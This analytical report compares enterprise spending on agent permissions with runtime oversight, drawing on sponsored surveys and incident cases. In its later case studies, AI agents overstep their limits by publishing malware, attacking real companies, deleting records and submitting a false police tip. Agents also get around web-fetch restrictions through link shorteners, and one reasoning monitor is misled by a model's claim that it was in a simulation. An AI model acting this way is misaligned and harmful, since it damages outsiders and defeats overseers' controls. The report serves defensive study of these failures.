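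Palo Alto Networks plans to combine Portkey's gateway with its identity product, Idira, and its monitoring product, Chronosphere. F5 wants to use Zenity's information about each agent's intended behavior to block harmful traffic. A customer of either company could eventually pay one bill for both permissions and runtime oversight, and its accounts wouldn't show how much it spent on each.

Mergers also create risks for customers that sign contracts now. Larger companies have already bought more than one in ten of the products in the catalog. Zeltser recommends asking what happens to the contract if the vendor is sold and whether customers can take their data elsewhere. If the retailer buys a monitor, it should also ask which customer messages leave its systems, and whether the refund agent stops or keeps running unchecked if the vendor's service fails.

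### How vendors define the problem

Identity vendors tend to describe an agent as a new kind of user. Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of Token Security, calls agents "a new type of identity" that older controls can't handle. Runtime vendors emphasize what an agent does with valid permissions. "A perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action," F5's Anand wrote. Both descriptions are accurate, and each supports the case for the speaker's own product.

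The surveys these companies pay for follow the same division. Token Security funded a January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 people and helped write its questions. Its headline result, that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems, supports buying a product that finds and registers agents. Three months later, the Alliance published *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which Zenity commissioned. It emphasizes that agents often exceed their intended permissions, which supports buying a product that watches and restrains them.

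Other sponsors also got results that suit their products. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* covers a report by the research firm EMA that recommends enforcing limits when an agent acts, rather than relying mainly on permissions set in advance. The report's sponsor, Cequence, sells runtime protection. Rubrik, which sells a product that reverses agents' actions, supported the research in Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026). In that survey, 98% of organizations had experienced a disruptive agent incident, and nine in ten expected more regardless of their safeguards. If safeguards can't prevent incidents, buyers have more reason to pay for a way to undo the damage. VentureBeat's June survey found a lower rate, 54%, even though it also counted near-misses.

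The choice of questions and answer options has a large effect on survey results, so sponsors can get helpful ones without falsifying anything. *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* from Akto, which sells runtime protection, found that 60% of security leaders gave top priority to "Policy Guardrails, Runtime Enforcement, and AI Traffic Monitoring". That option combines three kinds of runtime product, so a respondent who wanted any of them might have chosen it. A survey that combined identities, permissions and access reviews in the same way might find that most leaders put those first.

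The two groups of vendors are also adopting each other's arguments. Zenity's platform includes authorization, and Okta now sells "runtime identity security", which checks whether code should run "even if this agent is authorized". Okta's approach evaluates the sequence of an agent's actions and changes in its behavior, so it counts as runtime oversight under the test used for the retailer's controls. If the retailer's identity team bought it, the cost would probably still appear in the identity budget.

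## How well companies see and stop their agents

A company can pay for both permissions and oversight and still be unable to stop a refund agent that pays the wrong people. To control an agent, staff must know it exists, see what it does, judge whether that is acceptable, stop it in time and reconstruct events afterwards. Several 2026 surveys asked more directly what companies can do. Respondents described their own organizations, and nobody tested their answers. Most of the sponsors also sell agent security, so the exact wording of each question matters.

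### Knowing which agents exist

The research firm EMA surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for the runtime security vendor Cequence. They worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. According to TechInformed, 47% lacked an automated, centralized inventory of all their agents.

Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* covers 306 security chiefs and other senior security executives, a third of them in the UK and a quarter in Japan. In this group, 47% were confident they could identify every agent in their environment, but fewer than 30% strongly agreed that they could.

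A Cloud Security Alliance survey for Strata, which sells identity software, found that only 21% of organizations kept a real-time registry or inventory of their agents. This is a stricter standard than EMA's. An automated inventory that updates every night would meet EMA's standard but would miss an agent that ran for ten minutes at noon.

Even a complete list of agents is of limited use if nobody is responsible for them. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) describes a survey that Zenity paid for and helped to write, with 445 responses from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Only 15% said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Respondents could report only the unsanctioned agents they had found, and 54% reported between one and 100.

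Slow approval may be one reason staff don't declare their agents. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) summarizes an AWS report based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organizations. Some organizations still use review procedures designed for six-month projects. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. A company that adds another approval step in response to unknown agents could therefore end up knowing about fewer of them.

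Companies also deal with agents that belong to other people. Stojan reports that Arkose Labs found no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented in 97.7% of the AI agent sessions it considered legitimate. If a customer's agent sent a retailer a complaint about a broken kettle, the retailer probably couldn't tell that it came from an agent.

### Seeing what they do

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In the survey, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. A retailer that logs its agent's refunds but not its order lookups could truthfully claim the first but not the second.

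Palo Alto Networks surveyed 2,800 security executives and practitioners in 10 countries and found that only 36% could monitor how AI behaves in production (Riley, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*).

Salt Security, which sells protection for agents and the interfaces they use, used a stricter test in its October report, based on more than 380 responses. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* reports that just 12.5% of respondents could consistently follow an agent through every stage, from the initial instruction to the tools it used and the results. *The Era of Agentic Security is Here* (Schwake, 2026) reports that 48.9% could not monitor their agents in Salt's report from the first half of the year. If the two groups of respondents are comparable, nearly 40% of organizations see only part of what their agents do.

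Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents' connections, counted agents instead of companies. It estimates that 47% of agents at large US and UK firms are "not actively monitored and not secured". The phrase combines two failings, so the share of agents that nobody monitors is unclear. A high share wouldn't necessarily be bad. If the retailer had ten agents and monitored only the two that can move money, 80% would be unmonitored, but the retailer might still be spending sensibly.

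### Judging what they do

In EMA's survey, 34% of organizations checked an agent's authorization each time it tried to act, 38% reviewed their policies at intervals, and 21% gave agents permissions that stayed in place. The 34% figure probably overstates how many organizations consider the agent's behavior, because it would also include a company that only checked each refund against a fixed $200 limit.

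Okta found that 45% of security chiefs were confident they could authorize individual tool calls using clues about context and intent. This is higher than EMA's figure, even though EMA asked about a less demanding check. The difference may be because Okta asked what security chiefs believed they could do, while EMA asked what respondents' organizations did.

Fewer companies can recognize an attack. Only 30% of Palo Alto Networks' respondents could detect prompt injection, though 73% let agents modify code, the systems that release it, or production environments. At least 43% therefore allowed such changes but could not detect hidden instructions that might cause them. In the Zenity survey, 16% were highly confident they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had little or no confidence.

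About three-quarters of the organizations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey for Token Security rely on people to oversee at least some of their agents' actions. In the survey, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but had a person review riskier actions, and 24% kept a person involved in most tasks. Another 13% had fully autonomous agents. However, the experiments on approval suggest that human reviewers miss many bad actions.

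Zorz's figures seem to point the other way, since 70% now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year ago. But they may still require approval for other actions. The 70% would include a retailer that stopped approving $5 refunds but still approved larger ones. It would also include a company that followed AWS's advice to start with human approval and give an agent more autonomy once it proves reliable. It is more worrying that roughly three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment with nobody checking its work.

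### Stopping them in time

Estimates of how many companies can stop an agent automatically vary by a factor of three:

- EMA found that 32% could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes using automated mechanisms.
- Salt Security found that 17.5% could automatically interrupt an agent that behaved unexpectedly in production.
- The Token Security survey found that 11% automatically blocked an action when an agent exceeded its scope.

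Companies can meet EMA's criterion more easily than Salt's if the scope is a written list, because software can compare an action with a list but has to judge whether behavior is "unexpected." EMA's 11% reflects what companies choose to do, which may be less than they can do. Another 38% in that survey required human approval for an out-of-scope action, which also delays the action if the agent has to wait. In total, 49% put some obstacle in the agent's way. A further 24% only required a log entry.

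Stopping an agent often takes hours when people have to step in. In EMA's survey, 55% could detect a problem within hours but needed manual steps to contain it. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 58% in the Zenity survey took five hours or longer to detect and respond. Okta found that 26% could revoke an agent's access within minutes, while 5% could not identify or stop a rogue agent. In Palo Alto Networks' survey, 60% of organizations needed manual intervention to revoke access for nonhuman identities, which include agents and other software. Revoking or replacing a compromised developer credential, API key or similar secret took 2.5 days on average.

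Suppose the retailer's agent pays one fraudulent refund of $190 every 10 seconds. All 400 refunds take 67 minutes. If the retailer stops the agent after five minutes, it loses 30 refunds, or $5,700. If it takes five hours, it loses the full $76,000, unless it can reverse the payments. Five hours might be fast enough for an agent that drafts weekly reports, so a company needs to set a target time for stopping each agent based on how quickly that agent can do damage.

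Companies seem better at limiting what agents cost to run. VentureBeat asked 107 enterprises how they control what agents spend on tokens. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 30% relied on built-in caps or throttling and 25% on their own gateways to intercept runaway agents. Only 21% relied solely on logs they read afterwards. Token limits may be more common than automatic containment because software can enforce them without judging the agent's intentions.

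### Reconstructing what happened

About half of companies can reconstruct an agent's actions, though the share depends on how complete the record has to be. In EMA's survey, 46% could not easily and completely produce a record of what a specific agent had done over the previous 30 days. Palo Alto Networks found that two in five organizations could not reconstruct an agent's actions, rising to 46% in financial services. The figure may be higher in finance, despite heavy regulation, because financial firms have a stricter idea of what counts as a reconstruction.

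Logs often don't identify the agent that acted. At 53% of the organizations in Palo Alto Networks' survey, logs recorded agents' activity under a developer's identity or personal access token. An investigator then has to separate the agent's actions from the developer's before working out what went wrong. In the Strata survey, which set the strictest standard, only 28% of respondents could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system across all their environments.

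*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that seven of EMA's 202 respondents said they most often first learned of out-of-scope agent behavior from a customer or partner.

### Where the largest drop comes

Comparing one survey's figure for visibility with another's figure for stopping agents would mix up differences in ability with differences in wording and respondents. EMA and Okta each asked the same people about several abilities, which makes their results easier to compare:

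| Ability | EMA | Okta |
|---|---|---|
| Know which agents exist | About 53% have an automated inventory | 47% confident |
| Limit what agents can reach | 33% give new agents only the access they need | 46% confident |
| Judge individual actions | 34% check authorization at each action | 45% confident |
| Stop an agent within minutes | 32%, automatically | 26%, by revoking access |
| Reconstruct a month of actions | About 54% | No figure |

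In EMA's results, the largest drop in the share of companies, about 20 points, is between knowing about an agent and judging its actions as they happen. The share drops almost no further between judging and stopping, which makes sense because software has to judge an action before it can stop it automatically. More companies can reconstruct a problem than can contain one within minutes. This fits the incentives audits create, since an auditor can easily check that records exist.

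Okta's drop comes later, from 45% who are confident that they can judge actions to 26% who can revoke access within minutes. But this drop may come from the way Okta asked its questions. It asked whether respondents agreed with statements about the first three abilities, but for the fourth it asked how fast they could act. Counting only respondents who strongly agreed brings each of the first three figures below 30%, and the drop nearly disappears.

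Half of the organizations that rated their own governance as "advanced" could revoke access within minutes, nearly twice the average. Okta defined "advanced" as having automated, real-time access controls and continuous monitoring, so a higher figure was almost guaranteed. More strikingly, the other half claimed to have these controls but still couldn't revoke access that quickly.

### Confidence and practice

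In EMA's survey of 202 respondents, 94% were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave new agents just the access required for their task. So at least 60% were confident even though they gave new agents more access than the task required. Some may have trusted later reviews to remove the excess.

Other surveys show similar gaps between confidence and visibility. Palo Alto Networks found that 97% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could secure their AI applications and the components they depend on, almost three times the share that could monitor AI behavior in production. According to VentureBeat, 82% of executives in Gravitee's survey said their policies protected them from unauthorized agent actions, but only 21% of organizations had runtime visibility into their agents.

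Some of this apparent overconfidence comes from the questions. "Somewhat confident" is an easy answer to give about security in general, and the figures above 90% combine it with "very confident." On narrower questions, 16% of respondents were highly confident about detecting threats, and under 30% strongly agreed that they could identify every agent. Security leaders may know which abilities they lack and still feel fairly comfortable overall.

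EMA's Christopher Steffen offers another explanation, that "the gap is between what's written down and what's enforced". A retailer whose written policy requires least privilege might sincerely report that its agents have no excess access, even if an engineer gave one of them an administrator's account to meet a deadline.

### Loose permissions

Companies that buy permission products may still give their agents too much access, even when each agent has its own identity. EMA found that 54.5% of companies required every agent to have its own identity and enforced the rule, and another 32% had the rule but didn't enforce it consistently. Only 33% gave new agents just the access they needed, while 38% gave them broad standing access and reviewed it periodically.

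Okta found that 21% of organizations governed agents' access through shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions. A quarter treated agents exactly like human users, and 20% let the team that deployed an agent govern its access. VentureBeat's June figure for credential sharing was higher, at 69%, probably because it could include companies with only one shared credential, while Okta asked how companies governed access.

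Limits on agents also become outdated if nobody maintains them. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that most organizations restrict their agents' MCP connections to an approved list, but only 49% of those organizations have a dedicated team that regularly maintains and audits the list. Cequence also warns that many abandoned pilot projects left working credentials behind. It says that "31% of agentic AI pilots" had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned. But according to TechInformed, EMA asked respondents what had happened to most of their pilots that never reached production, which would make the 31% a share of respondents, not of pilots.

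Zorz's results are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that companies favor permissions. Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when they named their two main controls, only a quarter chose defining what an agent is permitted to do, which came last. Instructions and constraints built into the AI, containment from outside, and human oversight were all more popular.

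Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between systems, told Zorz that permissions for a new agent are hard to define and that nobody wants to disrupt useful work. He said companies plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio has a commercial interest in this explanation, but it is also consistent with how hard it is to predict what an agent will need.

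Of these sources, only EMA measures the use of both permissions and runtime oversight in enough detail to compare them. About a third of its respondents applied least privilege, about a third checked authorization at each action, and about a third could automatically contain an agent within minutes. Even if companies spend more on permissions, those in this sample haven't applied them more widely than oversight.

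### Why incident rates run from 29% to 98%

Estimates of how many organizations have had trouble with agents vary even more than estimates of how well organizations can see and stop them. AvePoint, which sells data governance and backup software, surveyed 750 IT leaders, and Enterprise DNA reports that 88.4% had experienced at least one agent-related security breach in the past year.

| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | What counted | Share |
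|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | Cequence | 202 | Out-of-scope action with measurable impact | 29% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | 445 | Security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Salt Security | Salt Security | More than 380 | Confirmed or suspected unexpected or unauthorized action | 50% |
| VentureBeat, June | VentureBeat | 107 | Incident or near-miss | 54% |
| EMA | Cequence | 202 | Out-of-scope action with impact, or a near-miss | 65% |
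| Cloud Security Alliance | Token Security | 418 | Agent-related incident | 65% |
| Gravitee | Gravitee | 750 | Experienced or suspected security or data privacy incident | 88% |
| AvePoint | AvePoint | 750 | Agent-related security breach | 88% |

The 98% in Economist Enterprise's research for Rubrik, which counted "disruptive" incidents, is higher still.

EMA's figure rises from 29% to 65% when it includes near-misses, which are problems that staff caught before material harm occurred. Nothing else about the survey changes, so this is the clearest evidence that the results depend heavily on definitions.

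Including suspected incidents matters too, but it can't by itself explain Gravitee's 88%. Salt also included them and got 50%. Only 86.4% of the organizations Salt surveyed had agents, so the rate among those with agents could be as high as 58%, still 30 points below Gravitee's. With samples of this size, chance can't explain that gap.

Gravitee also asked about data privacy, so its survey may include cases that other surveys leave out. One respondent reported that an agent meant to have read-only access was making calls with elevated permissions, according to nocode.tech's *88% of Companies Have Already Seen AI Agent Security Failures*. Some security teams would call that an incident, and others would just fix it as a configuration error.

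"Scope violation" is an equally loose term. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of a purchasing agent that is supposed to suggest vendors but emails one to request a quote. In the Zenity survey, 53% said agents exceeded their intended permissions occasionally or sometimes, and only 8% said they never did. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, called violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which treats every answer other than "never" as routine.

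These violations are also evidence of loose permissions. An agent can exceed its intended permissions only if somebody gave it more access than they meant to or failed to enforce the limit.

Company size doesn't explain the pattern. EMA's respondents worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees, yet they reported fewer incidents than Gravitee's, whose firms had at least 250, according to Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*. The growing use of agents over time doesn't explain it either, because Gravitee's survey dates from December 2025, only weeks after the Zenity survey that found 47%. The respondents' jobs may matter more. Gravitee surveyed chief information and technology officers, engineering executives and heads of software platforms, who may count technical failures as incidents when a security team would not. Who answered is also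 somewhat uncertain, because VentureBeat gives the sample for Gravitee's report as 919 executives and practitioners instead of 750.

AvePoint's respondents may not have distinguished agents from other AI. They reported breaches related to generative AI at a rate of 89.5%, nearly the same as for breaches related to agents.

Nearly every sponsor benefits from high rates. Gravitee cited its survey when it launched a gateway for agents, and Salt Security (2026) announced its Autonomous Defense product about two weeks after reporting that few companies could interrupt agents automatically. This shared interest doesn't explain why one sponsor gets 47% and another 88%, except through the questions they choose.

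The surveys could also miss incidents that nobody noticed. Only 1% of EMA's respondents were unsure whether an agent had acted out of scope, although 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of what an agent had done. Some of the one-third who reported no known violation probably should have said they were unsure.

All of these surveys count a company with 500 agents and one small mistake the same as a company whose only agent paid out $76,000. A better survey would record how many agents each company runs and how many times in the past year one of them caused a loss or forced staff to undo its work.

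## What incidents reveal about the two kinds of control

The surveys count companies that had an incident, but they don't identify which control failed. Individual cases come closer when there is enough detail to ask whether the access in place allowed what happened, whether anything could have alerted staff at the time, who noticed and how late, and which control would have stopped it. Seven recent cases have enough published detail to try to answer these questions: an outage at AWS, a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and five cases in which Anthropic's own models misbehaved during its testing and internal use.

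### A coding agent's outage at AWS

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, was disrupted in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the Financial Times' report that the outage lasted 13 hours and resulted from an AI coding tool's decision. Engineers had reportedly let Amazon's tools, including its coding agent Kiro, make changes on their own. The tools had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve what they did.

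Amazon calls the event "extremely limited" and says no customer contacted it about the interruption. It also denies the Financial Times's report that a second event affected AWS. According to the technology news site The Stack, a senior employee had told the newspaper of two outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

Both sides agree on the most important fact, that somebody had too much access. Amazon told the newspaper that an engineer was using a role (a set of permissions) that was broader than expected. The role therefore allowed the deletion, though only by mistake. A role without the right to delete a live system would have prevented the outage, and so would a rule that a person must approve any deletion in a live system. Software can apply that rule without judging the agent's intentions, because a deletion is easy to recognize. The narrower role would also have blocked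 repairs that require a deletion, while the approval rule would only have delayed them.

Amazon's main announced remedy is "mandatory peer review for production access", which could mean either kind of control. If a colleague reviews each role before an engineer receives it, that is a provisioning-time control and might have caught the excess permissions. If a colleague reviews each change to a live system, that is human approval and could have stopped the deletion even with the broad role in place. As The Stack points out, Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether it meant access by an agent.

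### The theft from Binance

On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.4 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarizes the account that the company published five days later:

- **June:** An engineer who worked on Binance's wallets downloaded a malicious copy of a common software installer. Binance detected the problem, replaced the computer and changed the credentials.
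- **September:** Fake recruiters persuaded a second engineer to download a test assignment onto a work computer. It contained malware that the computer's security software missed.
- **October 20:** The attackers used the second engineer's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and used the tool to compromise the computers of the wallet engineer and a third colleague.
- **October 29:** With a token from the wallet engineer's computer, they deployed a program on Binance's systems. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five wallets sent them 233 million units of the currency XRP, and other wallets sent two more currencies.

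The AI tool let the attackers move from one engineer's computer to two others, though the theft didn't start with the tool. In Muncaster's report, Binance doesn't explain what the tool could normally do on employees' machines. Tighter permissions would have closed the route if Binance had designed the tool to run commands there, but its official permissions might not have mattered if the attackers exploited a flaw in it.

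The stolen token is a clearer example of a static permission. It allowed its holder to deploy programs, and the attackers used it from the third engineer's computer rather than its owner's. A token tied to a secret key on the owner's machine would not have worked on that computer, but the attackers also controlled the owner's machine. A token that expired after an hour would have made the theft harder but still possible, because the attackers had nine days to wait for its owner to request a new one.

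When Binance responded in June, staff changed the wallet engineer's credentials, but by October the engineer's computer held another powerful token. Changing a credential replaces the secret without changing the permission attached to it, a limit that other companies could easily overlook.

Monitoring could have helped at several points. The attackers used one engineer's credentials on another engineer's computer, which a detector could have flagged. They were active on that computer between 17:15 and 19:56, and staff had up to two hours and 50 minutes to act before the first transfer and four minutes after it.

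No human reviewer could reliably have stopped the transfers once they began, but an automatic limit might have. With a combined cap of one million XRP a minute, the same withdrawals would have taken nearly four hours. A busy exchange might need a higher cap, and it would have to enforce it outside the system the attackers had compromised. Binance says the attackers used "an advanced transaction-authorisation method", which might have let them bypass a limit inside the wallet system.

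### Models that left a test environment

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can carry out cyberattacks. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In four exercises in 2026, all built by an outside partner, the models attacked real organizations instead. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access.

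Anthropic describes what each model did:

- **Claude Mythos 5** published malware on PyPI, the online library where programmers get most of their Python software. To register an account there, it first looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a free disposable email service. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.
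- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In four separate runs, it went after the same company, and the damage included bulk downloads of user data and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it realized that they were real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and found no way to do so.

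Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is a strong argument for sandboxing, but companies can't always cut an agent off from the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions online, using internet access the testers had given it on purpose.

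Also, none of the prompts stated which systems the model could attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 exercise with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that coding agents stay within limits when the request states them. Mythos 5, however, kept attacking when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

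The early Opus 4.6 case suggests that giving every agent a way to end its task would be a cheap improvement. Anthropic hasn't yet studied that case as closely as the others, so a stop command might not have been enough.

### Records that nobody read

Anthropic had complete transcripts of all these runs, including the models' written reasoning. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so even a monitor that checked every few hours would have had several chances to detect the problem. The company began its review only on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By then, the earliest of the three incidents known at first had gone undetected for about three months, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office. The letter also says that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

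The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that also involved internet access. In August, Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident among the missed transcripts, seven months after it happened. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

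There was one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. At five minutes per transcript, human reviewers would have needed about 767,000 hours for the second pass. A rule blocking connections to public addresses would have made most of that search unnecessary, at least for exercises that were supposed to run offline.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught such behavior "reliably". The cyberattack filters that come with Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three incidents, and auto mode's checker would have blocked two.

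These results are encouraging, but they overstate the monitors' effectiveness because Anthropic ran the tests after it knew what had gone wrong. The exercises also consisted of attacks, so a filter that blocks attacks would probably have blocked the legitimate part too, which is why testers routinely switch such filters off. A useful check would have to distinguish attacks on the practice machine from attacks on a stranger's machine. The simplest way to do that is a list of permitted addresses, which is a static permission.

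One type of monitor read the models' written reasoning after the event to find sabotage and reckless behavior. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. Auto mode removes that weakness by withholding the agent's explanations from its checker, but the checker would still have missed one of the three incidents.

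### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases, and indicated that it might have information about one of them. Its assignment was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

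Misconfiguration does not explain this case, because the assignment called for acting on real web pages, where submitting a form is an ordinary action. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, so the only check that worked in time was the website's own. The police learned of the tip after 81 days, when Anthropic told them on October 7, and then found it in the website's records. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that Anthropic found its latest batch of cases in a review that began in July. Some of the 81 days may therefore have passed between finding the tip and reporting it.

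Anthropic could have used copies of the web pages in a sandbox, where submitted forms would not reach anyone. It could also have let the model read live pages but not submit anything, which would have ruled out many of the example tasks. A runtime check would have had to recognize a murder tip as more serious than a newsletter sign-up. A person would see the difference at once, but would have to approve a long series of harmless forms before reaching the tip.

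Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the other cases from the same review into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms it shouldn't have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world effects.

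In several of these cases, an existing limit failed to stop the agent. Fortune reports that Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step. A link shortener creates a web address that redirects to another, so a check that examines only the address the agent supplies may miss the real destination. Anthropic describes most of the behavior as "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

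Persistent agents are a particular problem for static permissions. Suppose the retailer's gateway refuses a refund of $300 because the limit is $200. A persistent agent could pay two refunds of $150 on the same order, and both would pass. Lowering the limit to $100 wouldn't stop this, because the agent could pay three refunds of $100 instead. A check that uses the agent's history could catch this by looking for a refusal followed by smaller payments on the same order.

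### The cases side by side

| Case | Did the access in place allow it? | Possible warning at the time | Who noticed, and when | Tighter limits in advance | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS outage | Yes, by mistake | Deletion of a live system | Amazon's statement doesn't say | Would have stopped it | Approval of deletions would have stopped it |
| Binance theft | Yes, with a stolen token | Credentials used on another person's computer, sudden outflow | Binance's account, as reported, doesn't say | Might have stopped it | An automatic cap might have reduced it |
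| Mythos 5 package | Yes, by mistake | Contact with public addresses, new account on PyPI | Anthropic, up to three months later | Isolation would have stopped it | Live monitor probably, review of reasoning no |
| Opus 4.7 attacks | Yes, by mistake | Bulk downloads from a real company | Anthropic, up to three months later | Isolation would have stopped it | Probably |
| Research model break-in | Yes, by mistake | Entry into unrelated accounts | The model stopped itself; Anthropic found it up to three months later | Isolation would have stopped it | Probably |
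| Early Opus 4.6 break-in | Yes, by mistake | Failed attempts to end the task | Anthropic, seven months later | Isolation would have stopped it | Unknown |
| False police tip | Yes, on purpose | Form on a police website | Anthropic; the police learned after 81 days | A sandbox would have stopped it | Approval before submission might have stopped it |

The seven cases are weak evidence for spending on better permissions. The agent's access was a mistake in five of them, but four of those five came from exercises that the same partner built with the same kind of error. If those four count as one failure, access was a mistake in two of four cases, which is too small a sample to support conclusions about agents in general.

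The incidents differ more clearly in speed than in the type of control involved. Someone who read the Anthropic transcripts once a day could have cut short the longest runs, while the Binance transfers finished in the time it takes to open an alert. For the fastest harm, the realistic choices are narrower permissions and automatic blocks. Monitoring that only records activity helps in slower cases, but only if someone reads the records.

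### How companies explain what went wrong

Amazon attributes its outage to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. It told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence", because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error but points out that no person did. GeekWire says the underlying question is who, or what, is responsible when an agent causes damage.

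The fact that a person could have made the same mistake doesn't mean people would make it as often as agents. Suppose engineers with an overly broad role delete a live system by mistake once in 100,000 tasks, and agents with the same role do so once in 10,000. The same misconfigured role then leads to ten times as many outages per task when agents use it. Halving either the number of overly broad roles or the agents' error rate would halve the agents' outages. To decide where to spend its money, a company needs to know which of the two is cheaper to reduce, rather than which was the real cause.

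Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that blames the role. Anthropic had a similar reason to blame the test environment. Its July 30 report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the break-ins as closer to operational failures, on the grounds that the models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation.

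Six weeks later, Anthropic revised its explanation. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. The company now says it shouldn't have made strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude wrote. The revised explanation is worse for Anthropic's reputation, which makes it more credible, although the company also cites the incidents to support its call to pace frontier AI development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

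If these explanations determined the remedies, companies that blamed access would fix only access. Their announced changes are broader than that:

| Company | Limits set in advance | Runtime oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Peer review, if it covers the granting of roles | Peer review, if it covers each change |
| Binance | New access controls for the AI tool, old credentials withdrawn | Better detection of unusual behavior, stronger risk controls on wallets |
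| Anthropic, after the break-ins | Hardened test environments, requirements for outside partners | More thorough monitoring, live monitors that block actions |
| Anthropic, after the October cases | No live internet access in internal evaluations for now | None named in the reports above |

By August 31, when Anthropic's public explanation was still an operational failure, it had announced more monitoring. Its October response relied more on restricting permissions. Сизов reports that it cut off its agents' live internet access until it is confident that it can control them. It is also changing how it trains its models. Removing access is quick and certain, and a laboratory can run its tests without live websites for a while, but the retailer's refund agent can't do its job without access to the payment system.

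Blaming an incident on access can still influence other companies, which read the headline explanation but not the list of repairs. A security chief who reads that misconfigured access caused an outage will probably order a review of access roles. After the Binance theft, Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra called for tighter controls on employees' permissions and on what they can download and run on work computers. Those controls might have stopped the fake job assignment, but they wouldn't have helped against an attacker who had already reached the AI tool.

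Only Binance mentioned spending. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance* reports that the company is increasing its investment in AI-enabled detection. This fits VentureBeat's finding that incidents don't seem to increase demand for identity products, but it is one company's public statement, made days after a very large loss, and it gives no amount. Rebuilding the AI tool's access controls also cost money, though no one described that as an investment.

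### Why published cases are a biased sample

No published study appears to have sorted a large set of agent incidents by the kind of control that failed. Incident databases could provide the data, but each entry reflects the explanation available when it was written. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an OECD database, attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments. (The OECD says the database's entries don't represent its official views.) The entry is dated September 1, eight days before Anthropic published its revised explanation. A researcher who counted causes from such entries would classify all of these incidents as access failures.

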